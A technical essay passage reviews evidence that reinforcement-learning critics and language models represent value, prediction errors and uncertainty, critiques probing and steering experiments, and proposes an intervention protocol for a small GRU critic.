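They don't give K for these labels, so the table shows several possibilities. It assumes that the true value was the same before and after the paragraph, and that each estimate used fresh completions:

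| Completions K | Standard error at V = 0.5 | False errors kept at V = 0.5 | False errors kept at V = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 29% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 21% | 4% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 11% | 1% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 2% | under 0.1% |

With eight completions, about a fifth of the paragraphs that left V unchanged at 0.5 would count as large surprises. More completions reduce the number of false errors, but the rest are even more concentrated near 0.5. False errors also tend to come in pairs, because an estimate that is too high by chance makes the paragraph before it look like a success and the paragraph after it look like a mistake.

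Even with perfect labels, large errors would still be linked to uncertainty. A value can't go above 1, so when V is 0.9, no paragraph can raise it by more than 0.1. Large falls are possible but must be rare, because the changes have to average zero. At V = 0.99, at most 11% of paragraphs could change the value by more than 0.3, while at V = 0.5 there is no such limit. Selecting paragraphs with large errors therefore also selects uncertain moments, and activity that merely marks those moments would be more common in the selected paragraphs than elsewhere.

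The threshold also makes value and error hard to tell apart. If the value after a paragraph is above 0.7, a kept error must be positive, because the value would have had to start above 1 to fall by more than 0.3. If the value is below 0.3, a kept error must be negative. A coordinate that carries only the new value will therefore correlate with the kept errors. A true error signal should rise with the new value and fall with the old one, so an experimenter could distinguish it from a value signal by comparing paragraphs that end at the same value but start from different ones.

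In a model with 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the labels averaged 0.28 across layers. The correlation was 0.15 at a threshold of 0.1, 0.27 at 0.2 and 0.19 at 0.4. The initial rise fits the noise calculation, since small errors are mostly noise. But discarding small errors also widens the spread of those that remain, which by itself tends to raise a correlation. The drop at 0.4 may come from having fewer examples.

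Xu and colleagues also use the probe to guide the model. At the end of each paragraph, the model writes four possible continuations and the probe picks one. Accuracy on held-out MATH500 problems was 77.8%, compared with 72.2% for a random choice and 75.0% for a competing method. The signal evidently helps find good answers, but it needn't be a prediction error. All four continuations start from the same point and so have the same old value, which means that ranking them by prediction error gives the same order as ranking them by new value.

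The traces that most clearly resemble a dopamine neuron's activity come from individual answers. In one, the model starts with a low predicted value, and the activity of a coordinate in layer 5 spikes around the 200th token, where the model derives a key result. In another, the model starts with a high value, and the same coordinate dips between the 300th and 400th tokens, where the model makes a mistake. Averaging over answers can't have produced these shapes, whereas averaging over trials is the main doubt about the ramp seen in monkeys. But in the first version of the method, Xu and colleagues searched each layer for the 50 coordinates that best matched this pattern, and among thousands of coordinates some will match by chance. The same coordinate also made the top 50 on a second dataset, which is better evidence than the traces.

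They also zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers, which moved the peaks and dips of this coordinate, while zeroing a random 20% made little difference. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of neuron are connected. But in the smaller model, zeroing just 1% ruined most answers, so zeroing 20% could disturb a later coordinate for many reasons.

### A critic that reacts late to mistakes

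*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* examines a critic trained alongside a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. The critic's estimates at the last token of an answer were well calibrated. On 100 very hard problems, its calibration error (roughly, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates) was 0.06, compared with 0.17 for the best calibrated version of the model trained to state its own confidence. The two approaches were closer on easier competition problems, where each had the lower error in one comparison.

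The critic did much worse on obscure factual questions, which it had never trained on. The model answered only 3% of them correctly, and the calibration error was 0.67, so the critic's average value must have been around 0.7. It still ranked answers better than chance, with an AUC of 0.73. If the critic's value estimate reflected its lack of experience, it should have been lower here. The critic's internal activity might still have distinguished these questions from mathematics, even though its output didn't indicate that they were unfamiliar.

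Within an answer, the researchers found that the critic is a "semantic classifier rather than an uncertainty verifier". The value it assigns falls when the model identifies a contradiction, resorts to guessing or uses up its token budget without much progress. The value rises when the model verifies a conclusion or adopts a promising approach. But it doesn't fall at the mistake that led to the contradiction, or rise at the steps that led to the verified conclusion. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and show two sample answers.

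They attribute the delay to the critic's target, which is the correctness of the final answer rather than the current step. This accounts for some mismatches, such as a low value for a correct step on a hopeless route. It doesn't fully explain the delay, because a mistake usually lowers the chance of a correct final answer as soon as the model makes it. A critic that detected the mistake should therefore lower its value estimate immediately.

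The more likely reason is that the critic can't tell a sound step from a flawed one. This is state uncertainty. Suppose that 80% of steps that look like this one are sound and lead to success with probability 0.9, while the rest are flawed and lead to success with probability 0.1. The best available value is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A later contradiction reveals which case it is, and the value falls to 0.1. The earlier value of 0.74 is correct as an average over many answers, so the critic can be well calibrated and still miss every individual mistake.

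The critic may instead have learned to react to phrases such as "this is a contradiction" whether or not they are justified. To test this, an experimenter could insert a false claim of contradiction into a sound solution and compare the fall in the critic's value with the fall in the success rate of sampled completions. Completions can also show exactly when the chance of success dropped. With 100 completions from each side of a suspected mistake, the standard error of each success rate is at most 0.05, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would be obvious.

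The finding seems to conflict with the trace from Xu and colleagues, in which a coordinate dips at the mistake itself. Both could be right, since the language model may detect a problem that the critic misses, or some mistakes may be easier to detect than others. Each side has only two sample answers, from different models and different problems, so it's too early to treat this as a real disagreement.

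### Prediction errors learned from the prompt

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found TD-like signals without training a critic or rewarding the model. They gave Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text, three simple reinforcement-learning tasks in its prompt. The model can improve at such a task as it reads more examples, even though its weights don't change.

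Demircan and colleagues analysed the hidden states with sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that single features will be easier to interpret than single coordinates. Some features closely matched TD errors. Intervening on these features changed the model's later TD errors and its Q-values (the expected return for each possible action). This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the signals take part in the model's computation.

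The method also creates a new way to mistake a prediction error for a signal of uncertainty. Most sparse autoencoders pass their features through a rectifier, so a single feature can respond to positive errors or negative ones but not both. For a feature that responds to positive errors, the averaging formula from Niv and colleagues applies with the negative errors removed (d = 0). If the reward is binary and the values are accurate, the feature's average activity equals the variance of the reward, p(1 − p).

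In a model that learns from its prompt, earlier rewards can produce leftover errors during a later wait even when the weights are frozen. To test for these errors, an experimenter has to change the earlier rewards, keep the rest of the prompt the same and see whether the activity changes.

### What a matched-mean test would need

The value probe, the PPO critic and the correctness probes all predict a binary outcome. Binary outcomes with the same expected value have the same variance, so none of these results could pass a matched-mean test for outcome uncertainty.

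Demircan and colleagues' signals don't show whether the models represent uncertainty either, because Q-values depend only on the mean return and TD errors measure departures from it. A matched-mean test would be fairly easy to run with in-context tasks, since the experimenter writes the rewards into the prompt. One option could always give 5 points and another could give 0 or 10 with equal probability. After enough examples, both should have a Q-value of 5. If activity still differed between the options before the next reward, and kept differing when they swapped names, it would be a candidate for a real uncertainty signal.

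For longer answers, the test needs a reward with more than two levels. Programming problems would work if the score were the share of unit tests that a program passes. The experimenter could sample repeatedly to find some problems where the model's programs always pass half the unit tests and others where they pass all or none with equal probability. Both kinds have a mean score of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The experimenter would also have to match the two kinds for length and topic, because question length alone predicts success well.

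Binary rewards still allow a test for state uncertainty. A probe may give a value of 0.5 both to questions that the model gets right on half of its attempts and to questions that it always or never gets right. Sampling many answers to each question separates these groups. If some activity before the answer began also differed between them, the hidden state would contain information about whether the 0.5 came from the model's variable answers or from the probe's failure to recognise an easy or a hard question. Xu and colleagues sampled one answer per question, which is enough to train their value probe but not to separate the two groups.

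## How can one show that a network uses an uncertainty signal?

Activity that passes a matched-mean test may have no effect on later computation. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to change the activity and measure the effect. Experimenters usually use probes first to decide what to change, but a probe can also succeed by computing the uncertainty itself.

### What a probe can add

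For binary rewards the variance is V(1 − V), where V is the value, so a probe with a hidden layer can read the value from a critic, compute the variance itself and score very well on uncertainty even if the critic represents only the value. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. A control task gives each kind of input a random label, which the probe can only memorise. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. In the paper's part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

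For a critic trained on 20 cues, the control would assign each cue a random "variance". But if the critic has 50 units and its states for the 20 cues are linearly independent, even a linear probe can fit any set of labels perfectly. Selectivity would then be zero whether or not the critic encodes uncertainty. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem. Its method scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests suggested that the probe had learned little. The paper's explanation is that a representation can contain what a probe needs to learn even random labels.

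A probe can also exploit elapsed time, because uncertainty often changes as a trial goes on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in a way that would suit critics. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and transplants from early positions succeed more often. One control therefore gives every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. For a critic, "position" would be the number of steps since the cue.

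The best protection against memorised cues is to test the probe on cues and reward sizes it never trained on. Suppose the critic learns six cues, and the probe trains on the three with a mean of 4: a sure 4, an even chance of 3 or 5, and an even chance of 2 or 6. The test uses the three with a mean of 8: a sure 8, an even chance of 6 or 10, and an even chance of 4 or 12. A probe that decodes the standard deviation should output 0, 2 and 4. If the critic rescales rewards to their expected range, as the dopamine neurons seemed to, the outputs might be 0, 1 and 2, which would still be evidence of a general code. A probe that had memorised the training cues would not be expected to put the new ones in the right order.

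Researchers can also remove value from the activity before they train the probe. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen quantity, while changing the activity as little as possible. If the critic also contains nonlinear functions of value, this removal can produce an apparent uncertainty signal from value alone. Suppose one unit equals V and another equals the part of V above 0.5. With reward probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, linear removal of V leaves nothing of the first unit. It leaves the second at 0.10, −0.025, −0.15, −0.025 and 0.10, and these values have a correlation of −0.96 with the variance. Matching the means avoids this problem.

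### What a used signal should change

One can change the supposed uncertainty signal and measure how far the next observation moves the value estimate. If the network uses the signal, that distance should change. In a critic that only predicts the mean, the current estimate should stay the same, because the correct value depends only on the mean. A null effect on the current estimate is therefore not evidence against use.

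In the slot-machine example, where p is the unknown chance of a payment, a success raises the value by Var(p)/V and a failure lowers it by Var(p)/(1 − V). The gap between the two resulting values is the sum:

gap = Var(p) / (V(1 − V))

The gap is 0.33 for a new machine and 0.01 after 49 successes and 49 failures.

An experimenter should measure the gap between the values after a success and after a failure, not only the value after a success. Suppose the critic's state changes linearly, so that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the observation. Adding anything to the present state then shifts the next value by the same amount after either outcome. The value after a success may rise, which looks like a larger update, but the gap stays the same. The gap can change only if the state affects how the network responds to its input.

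Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, trained small recurrent networks to predict the next item in sequences of zeros and ones, where the probability of a one occasionally jumped to a new value. The main networks, GRUs with 11 units, reached 99% of the best possible performance. Training rewarded only accurate prediction, but a linear readout recovered the precision of the ideal estimate (the negative logarithm of its standard deviation) with a median correlation of 0.82.

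To test whether the networks used this precision, Foucault and Meyniel changed the state z in a direction u that doesn't affect the current prediction. If w is the set of weights that reads the prediction from the state, the condition is

w · u = 0

They chose the length of the change so that the precision readout moved by a set amount. Then they showed the network the next item and measured its effective learning rate, which is the change in the prediction divided by the prediction error. The learning rate rose when they lowered the precision and fell when they raised it, in proportion to the size of the change. The effect disappeared in networks without gating, without connections between units, or with untrained recurrent weights.

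This is the closest existing test of whether a critic uses uncertainty. The networks weren't TD critics, but if a one counts as a reward of 1, their prediction is the expected value of the next reward. The untrained networks are a useful comparison because precision could be decoded from them to some degree, yet changing it had no reliable effect on learning.

The prediction about current value assumes that rewards don't depend on later choices. If they do, an option's long-run value includes the benefit of what trying it might reveal, so changing the uncertainty signal should also change that value.

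In an agent that explores or avoids risk, changing the signal should alter choices. Suppose an agent picks the option with the highest sum of value and uncertainty. The first option has a value of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.10, and the second has a value of 0.55 and an uncertainty of 0.02, so the agent picks the first, by 0.60 to 0.57. Reducing the first option's uncertainty signal to 0.02 should reverse the choice. In an agent that subtracts uncertainty instead, the same reduction makes the option more attractive.

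Whether uncertainty should increase or reduce exploration also depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) points out that common exploration methods treat a changing reward rate and noisy outcomes the same way, because both make the estimate less certain. But exploring is worthwhile only if it provides information, and a noisy outcome provides less. Some uncertainty should therefore reduce exploration, so a researcher who expects uncertainty always to increase it could mistake a correct response for a failed test.

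### Four interventions

Activation patching copies activity from one run of a network into another. The experimenter runs the critic on a history that leaves it very uncertain and saves its state, then runs it on a different history that leads to the same value with less uncertainty and replaces part of its state with the saved activity. If later computation uses the copied part as an uncertainty signal, the gap should grow towards that of the uncertain run. If the information can be decoded but isn't used, the gap should stay the same. If the supposed signal was an artefact of averaging, the two runs don't consistently differ in it, so there is no signal to copy.

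Patching the whole state of a recurrent critic can't show that it uses an uncertainty signal, because the patched run must continue exactly like the uncertain one, wherever the critic stores the uncertainty. The test must patch only a few units or a single direction.

Erasure removes a signal instead of replacing it. With two matched conditions, the simplest method is to find the direction from one condition's average state to the other's and set the activity along it to a common average. If the critic uses that direction, its gaps for certain and uncertain histories should become more alike, while its values before the next outcome stay accurate. The gaps should not change this way if the signal is unused or is an artefact of averaging.

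Iterative nullspace projection, an older and much rougher method, trains a probe, removes the direction the probe found and repeats. *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds removed hundreds of dimensions from a language model and still left some of the target information, so any damage to the model is hard to attribute to losing that information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), this method disturbed the model far more than mean projection or LEACE did, though all three greatly reduced a probe's accuracy.

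Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the network's activity, so the experimenter can test several doses and both signs. If the network uses the signal, raising it should widen the gap and lowering it should narrow the gap, with larger effects at larger doses. Steering a signal the network doesn't use should have no effect at doses within the normal range. If the direction is an artefact of averaging, it has no special role in a single episode, so steering along it should have no more effect than steering by the same amount in a random direction.

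The last method is to train a sparse autoencoder on the critic's states, find a feature that tracks uncertainty and change its strength. Adding only the resulting change to the original state is best, because replacing the state with the autoencoder's reconstruction also introduces reconstruction errors. The predictions are the same as for steering, but a rectified TD error needs a separate check, because its average can equal the variance. Strengthening a feature for positive errors should raise later values whatever the next outcome is, whereas strengthening a feature for uncertainty should make the next value higher after a success and lower after a failure.

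### Interventions on agents and language models

Several recent studies have changed what recurrent agents store, though none changed an uncertainty signal. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studied agents that adapt during an episode. They typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but only about 50 when given the final internal state of an earlier successful episode. Randomising the dimensions of that state that the analysis had marked as important raised the number of steps back to about 250. These results show that the state contains the solution and that those dimensions are necessary for it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took directions found by probes and wrote them into the memory of an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, and the agent then formed and carried out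 worse plans. Both methods could be applied to an uncertainty signal.

Experiments on language models come closer to testing whether a network uses an uncertainty signal. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and an option to abstain. They built a steering direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added it to the model's activity on 500 other questions. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 59.2% and 53.7%, respectively.

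The effect is large, but Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence in a way that weakens the conclusion. They ranked questions by the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The model picks the option with the highest probability, so it abstains when that difference is negative. The steering direction therefore includes the tendency to abstain, and steering along it would change how often the model abstains even if the model had no separate signal for confidence.

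The mediation analysis by Kumaran and colleagues has the same weakness. It attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, but that shift is almost the decision itself. A direction built from questions without an abstain option would be a cleaner test. They decided against this because they wanted to steer the model in the same context where they had measured it. They did measure confidence without that option in another model, GPT-4o. Confidence that was 0.1 higher was associated with an abstention rate about 12 percentage points lower once the option was available. This evidence is correlational, but it avoids the circularity.

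Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only that the model uses its estimate of success. That estimate is a value, not a separate uncertainty signal.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has a better design for testing whether a model stores a signal and uses it later. The model answers a question and is then asked to rate its confidence. Steering at a position just after the answer, where the model can't yet have read the request for a rating, could still change that rating, while steering at two control positions had no effect. This suggests that the model computes something like confidence as it answers and retrieves it when asked.

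Other studies add useful controls. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) steered how often models switched to a new area of meaning. Steering raised the rate in Gemma-9B from 0.29 to 0.70, and reversing its sign lowered the rate to 0.07. The study also tested a random direction of the same size, with any component along the real direction removed. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compared the effects of an ambiguity direction on ambiguous sentences and on clear versions of them. A direction that makes the model hesitate equally over both isn't specific to ambiguity. *Dr. No* (2026), a method for making vision-language models abstain, includes a simpler comparison, which adds a constant to the score of the abstain option. If that works as well as editing internal features, the edit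 may only be an indirect way to favour abstaining.

*U-Space* (2026) steers along separate directions for four categories of uncertainty. In one example, adding the ambiguity direction while the model reasons makes it lose confidence in the targeted passage. Separate directions are promising because an experimenter could use them to test whether each kind of uncertainty has its own effect. But testing whether steering makes a model express doubt is less demanding than testing whether it makes the model learn more from the next piece of evidence.

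### When a successful edit misleads

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example of a convincing edit in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained 7-billion-parameter language models to apply a series of moves to a hidden state and write down the state after each move. Then they changed the model's internal record of the state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state on 80% and 91% of problems, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the move, the answer changed to match. The edit had therefore changed a quantity the model used in later computation, rather than just pushing it towards one answer. An uncertainty edit can be tested in the same way, by checking its effect after both a success and a failure.

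Ordinary steering did much worse when Shih and colleagues applied it to translation and to changing verb tenses. The edits that worked were 26 times as large as the natural difference in activity in one model and 77 times in the other. When reduced to the natural size, they had almost no effect. In one model, three other meaningful directions worked at least as well as the intended one. A large edit can evidently produce the expected behaviour without restoring anything the network normally uses.

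Even small edits can create unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with two units whose normal activity always lies within a circle of radius r. If the activity is (r, 0) in one run and (0, r) in another, copying the second unit's value from the second run into the first gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it may also activate a pathway that the network never uses in normal runs and produce the right result by the wrong mechanism.

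Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether one can detect when an intervention produces the expected answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. They planted extra pathways in four language models and ran 1.4 million interventions. The planted pathways were inactive on every normal prompt in the test set. On one task, choosing between "he" and "she", they looked at edits that gave the expected answer. Distance from the nearest normal state was worse than guessing at identifying which of these had worked through a planted pathway (AUC between 0.21 and 0.46). Edits that a program had optimised to give the expected answer were especially likely to use the planted pathways. In models with the more easily detected kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the optimised edits' successes on this task came mostly through the planted pathways.

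A better check is to limit every unit after the edit to its range in normal runs with the same output, then measure how much of the edit's effect disappears. When Liu and Chen did this, it identified edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism well if single units had left their normal range (AUC 0.82 to 1.00), but often failed if only the combination of units was abnormal. The planted pathways are a worst case. In two families of unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, an unmodified model from a third family, about 30% of one optimised method's successes on a grammar task relied on such units.

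*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, does this check by flagging a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the average is above 2. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between dimensions. For normally distributed activity with 100 dimensions, an ordinary sample is about √100 = 10 from the average, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the distance is rescaled. Liu and Chen also found the measure inconsistent across models and tasks.

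Steering that stays close to a model's normal activity reduces these risks. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along the curved set of states that a model visits, instead of in a straight line. Larger numbers made Llama 3.1 70B less certain on questions such as which weekday comes a given number of days after another. Steering around the circle of weekdays kept the days in order at each level of uncertainty. This suggests that the model stores the day and its uncertainty about the day partly along different dimensions.

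Redundant codes cause the opposite mistake, a null result for a signal that the network uses. If two units carry the same signal and later computation takes the larger value, erasing either one changes nothing. A recurrent critic may also rebuild an erased signal from counts stored elsewhere in its state. Erasing all known copies at every step helps. Patching also helps, because copying in a higher value can have an effect even when erasing one copy doesn't.

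The ablations in language models show that removing influential units can ruin performance without revealing what they encode. The comparison group should therefore have similar activity and output weights, as well as the same number of units. Editing an uncertainty signal that the network uses should also change only the gap and leave the critic's current values correct, whereas damage to a critic usually makes those values wrong.

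### A complete protocol for a small critic

The following experiment needs only a small GRU. Each episode has one slot machine and 20 plays, with five steps of waiting before each payment. During the wait, the critic learns to predict the next payment by undiscounted TD. Each payment ends one prediction and begins the next, but the GRU keeps its hidden state for the whole episode. The network's input includes the amount for about half of the payments. For the rest, the input shows only that a play took place, though training still uses the true amount.

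A cue at the start shows the type of machine:

- A wide machine pays 1 with a probability that can be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely.
- A narrow machine's probability comes from Beta(5,5), so it is usually near 0.5.
- A fair machine always pays 1 with probability 0.5.
- A steady machine pays exactly 0.5 every time.

The experimenter compares situations after the twelfth play, so the number of steps is the same. The last visible payment should also match where the machines allow it.

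| Machine and visible payments | Value now | After a payment of 1 | After a payment of 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, one success and one failure | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Wide, five of each | 0.5 | 0.538 | 0.462 | 0.077 |
| Narrow, one of each | 0.5 | 0.538 | 0.462 | 0.077 |
| Fair, any | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Steady, any | 0.5 | – | – | – |

The tests go in this order:

1. Train 20 networks from different seeds, freeze them and analyse each one separately. Check that their values and gaps are close to those in the table. If the gaps for the two wide histories don't differ, the critic hasn't learned to use this kind of uncertainty.
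2. Run the frozen-weight and single-episode tests on the activity in question, such as a unit whose average climbs during the wait.
3. Train a linear probe for uncertainty on the wide machines, using only states with a value near 0.5. Compare it with the control for time, then test it on the narrow machines.
4. Take the probe's direction and remove any part of it that affects the current value. Limit every edit to the difference that normally occurs between the two wide histories.
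5. Patch, erase and steer along that direction just before a payment, and show each edited copy a payment of 1 and a payment of 0. Repeat this with random directions of the same size.
6. Limit the network's later activity to its normal range and check that the effect remains.

A hand-built critic should go through the same tests, to show that they can detect a signal known to be in use. It needs only two stored numbers, a value V and an amount of evidence n, and this rule for each visible payment r:

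V ← V + (r − V)/(n + 1)

The amount n then rises by 1. On a wide machine, n is 4 after one success and one failure, and 12 after five of each. Changing n from 12 to 4 leaves V at 0.5 and widens the gap from 0.077 to 0.2. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a similar trainable design, in which the value estimate and the actor both receive a separate uncertainty statistic. That design would be a more realistic comparison, though a network given the statistic may not learn to use it.

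For the trained critic, the three accounts of the activity in question predict different results:

| Test | Used signal | Decodable but unused | Averaging artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two wide histories in single episodes | Present | Present | Absent |
| Probe tested on narrow machines | Succeeds | May succeed | Fails |
| Current value after an edit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap for "five of each" after copying the signal from "one of each" | Rises from 0.077 towards 0.2 | Stays at 0.077 | Stays at 0.077 |
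| Gaps for the two wide histories after erasure | Become more alike | Stay at 0.2 and 0.077 | Stay at 0.2 and 0.077 |

The narrow machines let us distinguish uncertainty from a count of visible payments, because a narrow machine with one success and one failure has the same uncertainty as a wide machine with five of each, but fewer visible payments. If we copy the signal from the narrow episode into the wide one, the gap should stay at 0.077 if the signal carries uncertainty and rise towards 0.2 if it carries the count.

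The fair and steady machines test outcome uncertainty, which was the subject of the dopamine dispute. A probe will probably tell them apart because their cues differ. But plain TD learning doesn't train the critic to use the difference in spread, so copying that difference into a wide episode shouldn't change the gap. If the gap does change, the critic may have a general uncertainty signal that this task doesn't require, and the experimenter should repeat the test with new cues.

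To test whether the uncertainty signal affects choices, the experimenter can add an actor that receives the critic's state as input and chooses between the machine and a sure payment of 0.52. When the edit raises uncertainty about a wide machine's rate, an exploring actor with many plays left should choose that machine more often, while an actor trained to avoid risk should choose it less often.

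Mixed results are likely in a trained network. If patching changes the gap but erasure doesn't, the critic probably has another copy of the signal. If erasure changes the gap but also moves the current value away from 0.5, the direction still carries information about value, and step 4 needs repeating. If neither edit changes the gap but the unedited gaps are right, the critic uses some uncertainty signal other than the one the experimenter edited.
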